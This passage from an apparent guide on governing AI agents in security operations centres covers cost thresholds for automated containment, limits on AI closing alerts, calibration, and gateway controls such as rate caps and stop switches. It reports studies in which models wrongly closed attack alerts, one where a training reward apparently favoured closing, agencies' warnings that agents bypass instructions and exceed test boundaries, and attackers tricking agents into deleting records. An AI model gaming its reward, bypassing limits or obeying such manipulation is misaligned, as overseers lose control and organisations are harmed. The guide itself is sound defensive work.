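In the invented company with 10,000 alerts a day, about 9% of the alerts the AI flags come from attacks. The examples below apply the rule to two actions, using p = 9% and costs that are also invented.

| | Isolate a laptop | Stop a payment server |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of a wrong action (C) | $2,000 | $500,000 |
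| Extra loss from waiting (L) | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Threshold, C / (C + L) | 3.8% | 55.6% |
| Expected cost of acting at once | $1,820 | $455,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting | $4,500 | $36,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Act | Wait |

Given the same evidence, the AI may isolate a laptop on its own but must ask before it stops a server. Even an alert that is probably false can justify an automatic action if the action would cause little disruption and a delay could cause serious damage.

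The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, derives the same threshold as 1/(1 + β), where β is the cost of a false negative divided by that of a false positive. For the laptop, β is $50,000 divided by $2,000, or 25. A SOC manager who cannot put a price on a delayed response may still be able to say how many wrongful isolations would be as bad as one delayed response. If the answer is 25, the threshold is 1/26, or 3.8%.

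*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, by Lee, Fan and colleagues, examines what intrusion detection costs an organisation. The part that defines its terms, *Cost Factors and Metrics*, separates the damage an attack does from the cost of responding to an alarm. The part on cost models, which Zadok (2000) put online, notes that an organisation can compare different kinds of cost only if it expresses them in a common unit, and that each site's policy can decide how to do this. In a SOC, the system owner is usually best placed to estimate C, and the people who investigate attacks are best placed to estimate L.

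Rough estimates are often enough. At a p of 9%, isolating the laptop remains cheaper until L falls below about $20,000 or C rises above about $4,900. If all the plausible estimates favour the same choice, arguing further about the exact figures is a waste of time.

### What the threshold assumes

The calculation is simple because it assumes that p is calibrated, errors are independent, the action works and the person decides correctly. Any of these assumptions can fail in a SOC.

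A score is calibrated if, for example, about 9% of the alerts that score 9% come from attacks. The figure has to come from the SOC's own alerts. With the Illinois centre's rate of attacks, the invented AI would have 1% precision, so isolating the laptop would no longer pass. The average can also hide differences between kinds of alert, for example if flags about servers are right less often than flags about laptops.

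A language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a measured probability. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated responses to a language model's verdicts on two days of alerts. The simulation isolated a machine or account only when the model's confidence was at least 0.95. It took 14 actions a day, of which an average of 1.3, or about 9%, were wrongful. A calibrated model would have been wrong at most 5% of the time. Two days produced too few errors to establish that the model is overconfident, but the result is a good reason to check confidence scores against outcomes before using them in the formula.

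Errors are not independent when they share a cause. A software update might make 300 laptops look infected within a minute. Isolating all of them could cost far more than $2,000 per laptop, because the call centre would have nobody left to answer the phones. A SOC therefore also needs a cap on how many machines the AI may isolate in a short time.

Real attacks also produce clusters of alerts. If all ten of the day's attack alerts came from a single attack, prompt containment would save $50,000 only once. The average L per attack alert would then be $5,000, and the threshold for isolating a laptop would rise to 28.6%, so the AI should wait. A SOC that estimates L per attack but p per alert can therefore justify far too much automation.

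Errors can also compound. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed actions build on earlier unreviewed actions, so the expected harm of each one rises with the share that nobody reviews. In this model, an organisation can sometimes minimise costs by reviewing only some actions. Without compounding, it would minimise costs by reviewing every action if the expected harm exceeded the cost of a review, and none otherwise. In the paper's example, the initial harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and costs are lowest when people review about a fifth of the actions. The numbers are illustrative, but the model shows why a SOC may want to review some actions even if each one seems too harmless to justify the cost.

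Isolation may also fail to stop the attack, because an attacker who has already stolen a password can continue from another machine. If isolation works a fraction q of the time, acting at once saves an average of q × L in a real attack, and the threshold becomes C / (C + q × L). For the laptop, the threshold rises to 7.4% if isolation works half the time. Below a success rate of about 40%, waiting becomes the better choice.

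The last assumption is that the person refuses every false alert and approves every real one. If the person approves everything, waiting for approval adds delay and no protection, so by the same arithmetic it is better to let the AI act alone, even on the payment server. But it is usually better still to fix the approval step, because the AI acting alone would be wrong just as often as a person who approves everything.

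L also depends on how long the AI would have to wait. If an analyst answers within five minutes during the day, L might be only $10,000. The threshold for the laptop would then be 16.7%, so at 9% the AI should ask. At night, when the wait is longer, it may act alone. A row in the matrix can therefore set different levels for different hours.

### Limits on the total harm

An action can pass the threshold and still be unacceptable. If the invented company isolated a laptop for every flagged alert, the hundred or so wrongful isolations would cost it about $200,000 a day. This is still cheaper than waiting under the original assumptions, because the ten delayed responses would cost almost $500,000. But the help desk could not keep up, and employees would soon look for ways around the security team.

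The AI has to meet leadership's limits as well as the threshold. The limit in the laptop row is five wrongful isolations a week. To stay within it while still catching all the attacks it now flags, the AI would need a precision of about 93%, far above the 3.8% threshold. Requiring two independent signs of an attack before isolation is one way to get closer to that precision, but the AI may then miss attacks that show only one sign.

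Actions that could cause a large single loss need a similar limit. If p for the payment server rose to 70%, acting at once would be cheaper on average, but there would still be a 30% chance of causing an unnecessary $500,000 outage. The formula compares only average costs, so a company that could not absorb that loss might reasonably require approval anyway.

The threshold also applies only to containment, so it does not justify letting the same AI close alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* simulated two policies. One sent every alert to a human, and the other let the model isolate machines or accounts when it was confident of an attack and close alerts it judged benign. The automatic policy cut the median time to containment from 28.7 minutes to 8.9 and the daily reviews from 76 to 6. But it contained only 17 of the 73 attack cases, compared with 32 under human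 review, partly because the model closed some attacks as benign. A SOC could keep the faster containment without letting the AI close alerts, but only if it sets a separate level for each action.

### Low-regret responses

The idea of deciding what to automate by its possible harm is older than AI agents. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) sorted responses by their benefit and their "regret", meaning the disruption they might cause to the organisation's own work.

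| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Remove malware, or lock an account after repeated failed logins: already common to automate | Patch software, or deal with a compromised essential website: automate only with oversight |
| Low benefit | Block a suspect address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted: the best place to add automation | Disruptive response to an unconfirmed threat: investigate first |

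The laboratory also pointed out that many organisations let an antivirus vendor block files automatically without knowing how it decides, but require staff to approve the same actions when their own tools propose them.

*Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) defines an action as low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, whether or not the warning behind it is correct. C is then close to zero, so even a small p meets the threshold, and the SOC can act without first proving that the threat is real. This matters because attackers often abandon an address before analysts finish investigating it.

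Frick applied the definition to indicators of compromise, which are addresses, websites or files associated with attacks. The software first removes known false positives and indicators that existing tools already block. If an indicator matches an "allow list" of resources the organisation needs, it goes to an analyst. For the rest, the software checks whether anyone in the organisation has ever used them. If nobody has used an indicator, the software blocks it, and people review how the process is performing instead of approving each block. Frick also recommends making each block easy to undo, since the organisation may later need a blocked site, for example when it takes on a new supplier.

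In earlier pilot work, the laboratory found that, excluding false positives, up to 99% of incoming indicators met this condition. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funded a pilot of the approach with state and local governments. According to CISA's *State, Local, Tribal, & Territorial Indicators of Compromise Automation Pilot*, the average time from identifying an indicator to blocking it fell from three days to about three minutes. Both figures come from organisations that developed or paid for the method, and "up to 99%" is a maximum. Neither figure measures how many blocks later caused trouble.

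Tests for low regret sometimes mix up the two probabilities. In a companion paper, *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*, Frick (2021) proposes checking how recently a domain was registered, because a new domain is less likely to be a critical resource, which is evidence about C. But he also counts an indicator as low-regret if trusted analysts are highly confident that it is malicious, which is evidence about p. Blocking a malicious address can still be very disruptive if a legitimate service shares it. The allow list catches some of these cases if it is up to date.

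Isolating a laptop is not low-regret in Frick's sense, because it usually interrupts somebody's work. The cost threshold extends his method to disruptive actions, but the SOC then needs a trustworthy estimate of p, which low-regret blocking was designed not to require.

### Reversible actions that still do harm

Sasha Slankamenac, writing in IT-Online, offers a more careful version of the common rule of automating whatever is reversible. He would let the AI act with little or no approval when an action has limited impact and people can easily undo it, and would narrow the AI's authority as actions reach further, become harder to reverse or change who has access to what. He suggests that leaders might accept that one or two percent of automatic actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. That figure is one consultant's illustration, and the simulated language model did worse,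 with wrongful actions at 9% under the stricter setting and about 12% under the looser one.

Reversibility alone is a poor test, because the harm continues until someone reverses the action. *SecODD* (2026), which adapts a safety concept from self-driving cars to cyber defence, gives a hypothetical example. During an approved data migration, an agent sees files being renamed in bulk on a critical server and mistakes this for ransomware. It cuts the server off from the network, ends user sessions and freezes an account that software uses to log in. The rollback works as designed, but a customer-facing service has already gone down.

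The agent in this example had no information about the migration. *SecODD* recommends reducing the agent's authority whenever such information is missing, requiring two independent indicators of ransomware before containment, and suspending that authority after repeated false positives on the same class of critical systems. These measures make wrongful containment less likely, but they don't make containment easier to reverse.

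Published schemes differ on whether reversibility is enough to let an AI act without approval. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, an agent at the third of five levels may do so if the action is reversible or comes with a way to mitigate the harm. Isolating the payment server could qualify. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets levels for classes of security action, requires actions at its corresponding level to be reversible, to have bounded consequences, and to allow a person to stop them in real time. Isolating the payment server would fail this test unless the company could keep the cost of an outage small.

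How small C must be depends on the threshold. Suppose the $500,000 cost of wrongly stopping the payment server comes from a two-hour outage at $250,000 an hour. With p at 9% and L at $400,000, acting at once is cheaper only if C is below about $40,000, which is less than ten minutes of downtime. That time has to cover noticing the mistake, deciding to reverse it and restoring the service, and a vendor's promise that one click restores the server covers only the last step.

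Noticing a mistaken action can be the slowest part of reversing it. An employee with an isolated laptop will probably call the help desk within minutes, but someone who never saw an email will not know that it is missing. In the phishing row, emails the agent removes can be restored for 30 days before the quarantine deletes them. If nobody checks the quarantine in that time, the removal becomes permanent.

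The rule also excludes some actions that an AI could safely take alone. Ending a suspicious process on a spare test machine may permanently destroy whatever the process held in memory. But if the machine does no useful work and the SOC has already saved the evidence it needs, almost nothing is lost. Automating that action is safer than automating a shutdown of the payment server, even though the shutdown is fully reversible.

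## Rules for AI that ranks and closes alerts

A SOC needs rules that limit which alerts its AI may close, because wrongly closed alerts are hard to notice. A user whose laptop is wrongly isolated calls the help desk, but when the AI closes an alert about a real attack, only the attacker knows that anything happened. The SOC may not learn of the mistake until it finds the damage weeks later, if it learns at all.

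People miss attacks too. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, conducted for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Sixty percent said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning it risked exposing customer data, taking systems down or disrupting the business. The average organisation left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. These figures are self-reported and suit the sponsor, but they suggest that without AI, many alerts would get no review.

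### Deleting, suppressing, closing and ranking low

A SOC can get an alert out of its analysts' way in several ways, and some make mistakes much harder to find than others.

| What happens to the alert | What remains | How a mistake can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | At most the raw logs | Another alert, or the damage |
| Suppressed | The raw logs, sometimes a hidden alert | Someone reviews the suppression rule |
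| Closed with a reason | The alert, the verdict and the evidence | A spot check, or a later alert about the same account |
| Moved down the queue | An open alert | An analyst reaches it |

A suppression is a standing rule that keeps matching alerts away from analysts. It can hide alerts after a tool has raised them, or narrow the detection rule so that the tool never raises them. Unlike a wrong closure, which hides one alert, a wrong suppression hides every matching alert until someone removes the suppression rule.

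An AI has no good reason to delete alerts, since storage is cheap and investigators may need them. If it closes an alert, it should record a reason specific enough to check, such as "approved backup job, ticket 4127", rather than "false positive", which only repeats the verdict. Software can then reopen the alert if the ticket is for a different server.

### How often language models close real attacks

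Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of company logs and made each AI search them before deciding whether to close an alert. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* used a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 26 types of attack. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on sets of 100 and 35 alerts. The table gives the two kinds of error separately.

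| Study and AI | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts wrongly kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tsegai and colleagues, best of five common designs | 91 of 225 alerts | 1 of 1,022 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, their own design | 7 of 225 alerts | 12 of 1,022 |
| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Gemini 4 | 12 of 39 attacks | About 10% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 50 alerts | 4 of 50 |
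| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-4o-mini | 7 of 50 alerts | 18 of 50 |

The best common design left only one harmless alert in its queue, so the queue would have looked excellent to analysts. But the design also closed 91 attack alerts, which the analysts would not have seen.

Claude's results look better partly because the task was easier. Tsegai and colleagues point out that that benchmark pairs each alert with a selected recording of network traffic, so the model does not have to work out where to look. Newer models may also explain some of the gap, since Tsegai and colleagues used GPT-4.1, from April 2025. But Gemini 4, a 2026 model, wrongly closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack. It missed 12 attacks entirely, rather than 21, because some of the attacks had other alerts.

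None of these tests provides much evidence about quiet attacks on user accounts. In Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of noisy website scanning. Only two concerned an attacker gaining higher privileges, and the researchers' own design missed one.

### Alerts the AI may not close or bury

The simplest protection is a list of alert types and assets that the AI may never close. It might include alerts about someone switching off logging and every alert about the servers that manage the company's logins. The AI can still investigate these alerts and draft a verdict, but only a person can close them. This prevents a single convincing but wrong verdict from hiding the most damaging attacks.

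The list gives analysts more work. In the hypothetical company with 10,000 alerts a day, the AI leaves 110 for analysts. If 5% of the alerts it now closes were on the list, analysts would get about 495 more, for a total of about 600. The SOC therefore has to keep the list short or first make the noisiest detection rules on it more precise.

The pipeline recommended in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* has a similar rule. Alerts with a combined risk score of at least 0.9 skip the language model and go straight to analysts, as do certain rare and severe signals. In three simulations, the detection tools found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts this way. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, though it lost four in three new simulations. The same pipeline detected only 17% of attacks of types that its detection rules had not been tuned for, and a never-close rule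 can't help when the tools don't raise an alert.

A priority floor is the lowest rank the AI may give to alerts about certain accounts or systems. It keeps an unremarkable alert about a powerful account from falling to the bottom of the queue. Ndichu and colleagues report that SOC research finds it inadequate to rank alerts only by the severity a security tool assigns, and that organisations without an inventory of their assets are unlikely to gain much from advanced ranking. The inventory has to reflect business importance as well as technical privileges, because a payroll administrator may look like an ordinary user to the IT department but be able to redirect everyone's salary.

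When a floor raises an alert's rank, analysts have less time for the others. If they can read 100 alerts a day and 80 qualify for the floor, they can read only 20 of the rest, which may include a real attack on an ordinary laptop.

### Evidence, doubt and missing logs

Each verdict should come with the log entries behind it, the searches the AI ran and, for a closure, the fact that makes the activity harmless. An analyst can then check the closure without repeating the investigation. But a verdict that cites real events can still be wrong. In the triage tests in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the models cited only events that were in their evidence, yet they closed alerts for many attacks.

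The rule must therefore specify how much evidence the AI needs. In the design by Tsegai and colleagues, the AI needs concrete signs of an attack to escalate an alert, and either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search to close one. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, whereas the common designs made roughly equal numbers.

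The full system costs about 11 cents per alert, or $1,090 a day for 10,000 alerts, compared with about $160 a day for the cheapest common design. Much of the extra cost comes from a second agent that challenges the first one's conclusion and a third that decides between them. These two agents correctly reversed 31 conclusions, all of them false alarms. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The subset had only 54 attack alerts, but the result suggests that the first agent's stricter investigation prevented most of the misses and that the other two agents mainly removed some false alarms.

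Asking a model to review its own answers made its decisions less accurate. In one common design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

**The AI should be able to answer "undetermined".** If it can only answer "attack" or "harmless", it has to guess when there isn't enough evidence. The design by Tsegai and colleagues still has to choose one of the two in its final round. An "undetermined" verdict, which researchers call abstention, sends the case to a person with a note of what is missing. The case must then stay open until someone answers, because closing it automatically after an hour would treat an uncertain case as harmless.

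An AI that referred every alert would make no automatic mistakes, but it would also do no useful work. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), which studies how an AI assigns alerts to attack techniques, therefore measures both the abstention rate and the share of attack alerts that the AI labels correctly by itself.

People can also get the referred cases wrong. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who recognise 90% of the attacks they review. When they review all alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The AI should refer cases where a person can add something, for example by phoning the user.

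**Before an AI closes an alert because its searches found nothing, there should be a check that the logs were there.** An empty search result can easily mislead an AI. One common design tested by Tsegai and colleagues closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across all five designs, the AI closed the alert in 1,148 investigations that found no records, and 82% of those closures were correct. Closing alerts at random would have done about as well, because 82% of the alerts in the benchmark were harmless.

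In that benchmark, the AI often searched in the wrong place for logs that existed, but in a working SOC the logs may be missing. In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo of the security firm BlueVoyant gives the examples of a firewall update that breaks the software for reading its logs, and months of missing data. The AI should treat an empty result as evidence only after separate software confirms that the search ran properly and that each relevant source was sending its usual volume of records at the time. The Australian Signals Directorate advises buyers to ask vendors how their AI behaves when a data source is unavailable or degraded.

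With this check, if one important source fails, hundreds of alerts can become undetermined at once. It is better to treat this as a single outage and have the AI repeat the searches when the records arrive than to send each alert to an analyst.

### Waiting times and changes to the rules

If nobody reaches the bottom of the queue, ranking an alert low has the same effect as closing it. A maximum waiting time prevents this by sending any alert to a person once it has waited, say, 24 hours. This is too slow to stop an attacker who needs only minutes, but it limits how long the attacker can go unnoticed.

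The rule works only if the SOC has enough analysts. If 300 low-ranked alerts reach the limit each day and analysts have time for 200, the backlog grows by 100 a day. Somebody then has to add staff, improve the detection rules or accept in writing that some alerts will go unread. Turning off a detection rule also reduces the backlog, but less visibly. In the survey that Kohgadai reports, 40% had done this, or said they might, because they lacked the resources to investigate the rule's alerts.

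Changes to detection rules and closing thresholds need separate approval because they affect future alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Exclusions stop a rule from raising an alert in certain circumstances. Maintainers added them 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique.

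One of these rules detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus software kept setting it off, so a maintainer excluded every account belonging to a machine rather than a person. The fix was reasonable but had no end date. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that such exclusions survive because people usually review a rule when it raises too many alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted the review. They also found that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of file-path exclusions by choosing a suitable file name.

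A public collection may differ from a SOC's private rules, but the same pressures exist in both. The person who wants a shorter queue should not be the only one to approve an exclusion, and each exclusion should expire unless someone renews it. False alarms continue while an exclusion awaits approval, so the SOC could let analysts add one-day exclusions by themselves. Expiry dates are more important when an AI drafts exclusions, because adding them becomes even easier.

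### Confidence scores and the threshold for closing

Among the alerts that these rules leave to the AI, the SOC may want it to close only those it is confident are not attacks. This requires a calibrated score, one that matches how often alerts with that score are attacks. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) warns that thresholds based on uncalibrated scores may not match the actual risk.

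A language model generates its stated confidence as text, so the number may not be calibrated. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes small models that gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because all their training examples contained that number. As a result, a rule that allowed alerts to be closed only at 0.9 or above did not block any closures.

To check the AI's scores, the SOC needs alerts whose causes it knows and that the AI was not trained on. Suppose the AI gives 2,000 of these alerts a 1% chance of being an attack, and 60 of them are attacks. The actual rate for that score is 3%, so the SOC should use 3% when setting its threshold.

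Calibration can fail. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a model on synthetic decisions that included security containment. After calibration, the system still missed its error target, and some of the security decisions it accepted without escalation were wrong despite high confidence.

A SOC can't assume that a score calibrated on past attacks will hold for new kinds of attack. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, trained detectors on six families of web attack and tested them on a seventh. When the seventh was path traversal, in which a web request tries to reach files outside the folder that the site serves, one detector gave 37% to 60% of these attacks less than a 5% chance of being an attack, depending on the training run.

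Once the score is calibrated, the threshold for closing follows from two costs. Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, R the cost of a review and M the loss if the SOC misses the attack. If a review would catch the attack, closing is cheaper when p × M < R, and so

p < R / M

With made-up values of $20 for R and $500,000 for M, the AI may close an alert only if the chance of an attack is below 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. An alert with a 1% chance of being an attack should therefore go to a person, because that chance is below the earlier 3.8% threshold for isolating a laptop but 250 times the threshold for closing the alert.

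The invented AI passes this test on average, since it misses one attack alert in about 99,000 closures. If it missed 40% of attack alerts, like the best common design in Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, it would miss one in about 2,500 closures and fail by a factor of ten. But a SOC can hardly verify a risk as small as 1 in 25,000, because it would have to check about 75,000 closed alerts and find no attacks to be 95% confident. This is a good reason to keep the never-close list even if the scores look well calibrated.

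Many SOCs will instead start from the number of alerts their analysts can read. Kisielewicz and colleagues set thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless requests reached the slower, more thorough review. This limits the workload but not the number of missed attacks. At these thresholds, the detector that had never seen path traversal escalated only 50% to 81% of those attacks. Two commercial models escalated at least 97.6% of every attack family, although their training data may have included these public attacks. A SOC can also limit the share of attacks missed. Ndichu and colleagues put this limit at typically under 2% for filters in production. At the invented company, which has ten attack alerts a day, a 2% limit would still allow one wrongful closure every five days.

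### Learning from analysts' verdicts

Ndichu and colleagues report that designers often train alert filters on analysts' past decisions. If analysts keep closing alerts about a certain backup program, the AI learns to rank them lower. This saves work, but it lowers a threshold without anyone approving the change.

Analysts' verdicts may be poor training data for the AI. An analyst who closes 40 alerts in a minute at the end of a shift gives them the same "harmless" label as one who investigated each of them. If the AI also learns from its own closures, it will treat its mistakes as confirmed facts. An attacker could set off many harmless alerts of one type, wait for analysts to close them and then hide a real attack among similar ones. The Australian Signals Directorate lists such abuse of feedback loops among the threats to ask vendors about.

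A SOC can reduce these risks by training only on verdicts that an analyst backed with evidence, and by having people label a sample of the alerts that the AI closed. Each retrained model should go through the same approval as a new threshold. These rules slow the model's learning, so analysts will see some familiar false alarms for longer.

The rewards used in training also matter. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a model gained one point for closing a harmless alert and lost one for closing an attack. It gained half a point for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a harmless alert to review. If p is the probability of an attack, closing scores an average of 1 − 2p and review scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. The cost calculation above put the limit for closing at 0.004%. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36%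 of alerts about attack types it had not seen. Afterwards, it closed 43% to 86% of them, depending on the run. The paper gives the reward as a likely explanation but does not prove it.

### A payroll login at 2 a.m.

At 2:04 a.m. in Chicago, someone logs in to a payroll administrator's account from Lisbon, where it is just after eight in the morning. The password is right and the login passes the second security check. A tool raises a low-severity alert about the unfamiliar location. The AI finds a Lisbon conference in the administrator's calendar, no failed logins and no changes to employees' bank details. It attributes the login to travel and rates it harmless with 96% confidence. Without further rules, it would close the alert.

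The company's never-close list covers changes to bank details but not logins, because staff often travel. The priority floor still applies, because the head of payroll has listed every account that can redirect salaries, so the alert goes near the top of the queue despite its low severity.

The AI's stated confidence doesn't justify closing the alert. Nobody has checked whether the score is accurate for alerts like this one, and even if it is, there is a 4% chance of an attack, which is a thousand times the limit in the earlier example.

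The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The calendar entry shows only that she planned to be in Lisbon. The lack of failed logins means little, because a thief with the right password does not need to guess. (In an example from Tsegai and colleagues, the AI correctly closed an alert about repeated mail logins partly because none had failed, but those logins came from inside the company's network.) A login from her usual company laptop would be better evidence, but this device is new. The log check then shows that the payroll system last sent records at 11:40 p.m., so the AI could not have seen any change to bank details made after the login.

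The AI returns "undetermined", lists the unknown device and the missing payroll records, and sends the case to the night analyst with a 15-minute waiting limit. At 2:16 the analyst calls the administrator on the number in her personnel file. She is at home in Chicago, having cancelled the trip last week and forgotten to delete the calendar entry. The analyst ends the session, disables the account and asks the payroll team to check all bank details before the next payment.

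If she had answered from Lisbon, following the rules would have taken the analyst a few minutes. The analyst would have closed the alert with "travel confirmed by phone" as the reason, and might have wanted to suppress further alerts about her logins from Portugal. A colleague would have had to approve that exclusion, limit it to the device she had confirmed as hers and set it to expire on the day she flew home.

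## Technical limits on automated response

The tool that isolates a computer generally carries out any command with valid credentials, even if the AI that issued it is wrong. A SOC therefore needs checks between the model that proposes an action and the tool that performs it.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

Even rare lapses add up when a limit exists only in the agent's prompt. For example, a prompt might limit the agent to isolating five laptops an hour. The invented company's AI flags about 110 alerts a day, so if the agent broke an instruction once in every 1,000 decisions, it would do so about every nine days. If separate software counts the isolations and blocks the sixth, a lapse by the model has no effect unless that software fails too.

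The rate of lapses can also change without warning. *The future of governing AI agents*, by the security software vendor Elastic, points out that the same alert with the same context can lead to different decisions, and that swapping the model changes an agent's reasoning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by Sophos, another security vendor, advises defenders to assume that attackers will compromise the model and to rely on controls outside it. In July, after agents exceeded the boundaries of a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to keep a way to halt agents and reverse their actions.

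Limits outside the model are crude because a cap on the number of isolations applies regardless of whether each one is justified. Instructions to the model are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad requests that reach the other checks.

### One request to isolate a laptop

Suppose an agent concludes that malware is running on a salesperson's laptop. To isolate the laptop, the agent must send a request to a gateway, a separate program that holds the isolation tool's credentials. The request includes the command, the laptop's identifier, the evidence and a duration. The agencies recommend a similar arrangement where a central point verifies identity and authorisation for every request. The gateway applies eight controls.

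| Control | What it takes in | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The request's digital signature and the register of agents | Whether a registered agent sent the request |
| Permission | The agent's role and the type of machine | Whether this agent may isolate staff laptops |
| Allowed actions | The command and its settings | Whether the SOC has approved this command in this form |
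| Protected assets | The laptop's identifier and the asset inventory | Whether the request needs a person |
| Rate cap | The number of recent isolations | Whether to act now or hold the request |
| Expiry time | The requested duration and the maximum | When the isolation ends unless someone renews it |
| Rollback | The laptop's current state and the release command | Whether the SOC can undo the action, and how |
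| Stop switch | A setting that only people can change | Whether any automatic action may go ahead |

The agent needs its own identity. If it uses an analyst's login, nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. But a valid signature on a request shows only which agent's key signed it, so it gives no protection if someone has stolen the key or tricked the agent into sending the request. Credentials can also leak between agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose powerful access token passes to a less privileged agent during a handoff. An attacker then gets the second agent to publish or delete a private code repository.

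An agent should have only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. The security foundation OWASP adds "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting the minimum autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. An agent that may only isolate laptops has little privilege, but a lot of agency if it can do so all night without supervision. Permissions can't enforce least privilege when a product's roles are too broad, for example if a single "responder" role covers both isolating laptops and wiping them.

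The allowed-action list can compensate for a broad role, because the gateway will not forward an unlisted command, such as a device wipe, even if the tool would accept it. In March 2026, attackers who had broken into the medical device maker Stryker triggered factory resets on more than 200,000 devices, according to AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026). No defensive AI was responsible, but a containment agent with the same power to wipe devices could cause the same harm.

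The list of permitted commands fails if an entry is too general. A "run script" entry permits almost anything, and so does a tool that accepts plain-language instructions. In another of Sotiropoulos' examples, an attacker exploits the command "clean old items" to have valid records deleted. The gateway should accept only fixed commands with fixed fields. A list of forbidden commands protects less well because it will not include commands the vendor adds later.

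The protected-asset list depends on an accurate inventory. A network address can move from a laptop to a payment terminal within a day, so the gateway should look up a permanent device identifier just before it acts. If it cannot identify the machine, it should refer the decision to a person. The list can also miss dependencies. Isolating an unlisted login server could bring down a listed payment server that relies on it.

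An expiry time prevents a laptop from staying isolated for days because someone forgot to release it, but it may return an infected laptop to the network. The gateway can warn an analyst half an hour before the isolation expires and, if nobody answers, give the laptop restricted access instead of fully releasing it. The timer should run in the isolation tool if possible, because a timer in the gateway will not release anything while the gateway is down.

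Rolling back a laptop's isolation fails if the isolation cuts the connection that the release command has to use. The agencies recommend a way to return an agent to an earlier version that worked, but this does not release any laptop that the faulty version isolated, so the SOC should treat restoring the agent and restoring the laptops as separate tasks.

The stop switch must also block commands already waiting in the isolation tool's queue, or laptops will keep going offline after someone uses the switch. It should leave the release command working. It should not depend on the ordinary login system, because a faulty agent may have disabled the accounts of the people who need to use it.

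Any of these controls may be unavailable when a request arrives. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Stopping protects the business from a wrong action but lets a real attacker continue, so the gateway must alert the analyst on duty whenever it cannot complete a check.

### What the SOAR guidance requires first

Some SOCs could use their SOAR platform as the gateway. The agent would request a playbook that contains the checks. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on these platforms, which CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation* presents as joint work with international partners, says they need several kinds of specialist. Security staff identify what to automate, and platform engineers design the automation. Developers assess how it could affect the organisation's own software, while lawyers or compliance staff look for regulatory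 consequences.

According to the guidance, SOAR platforms are generally unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM or an experienced security team. It recommends investing in effective log analysis first. An organisation that isn't ready to automate a fixed playbook is even less ready to let an agent choose when to run one.

The guidance also identifies a conflict between protecting the SOAR platform and using it. An organisation can protect its security logs and SIEM from attackers by placing them in a separate part of the network, but a SOAR platform placed there may be unable to reach the machines it should contain. An attacker might also use any connection that the SOC opens for containment, so the gateway should have only the connections that its approved commands need.

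### One bad indicator and 2,000 laptops

Suppose a threat-intelligence feed wrongly lists an address used by the company's video-meeting software. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 2,000 laptops connect to that address. The AI classifies every laptop as infected and sends 2,000 isolation requests, all of which pass the identity, permission and asset checks.

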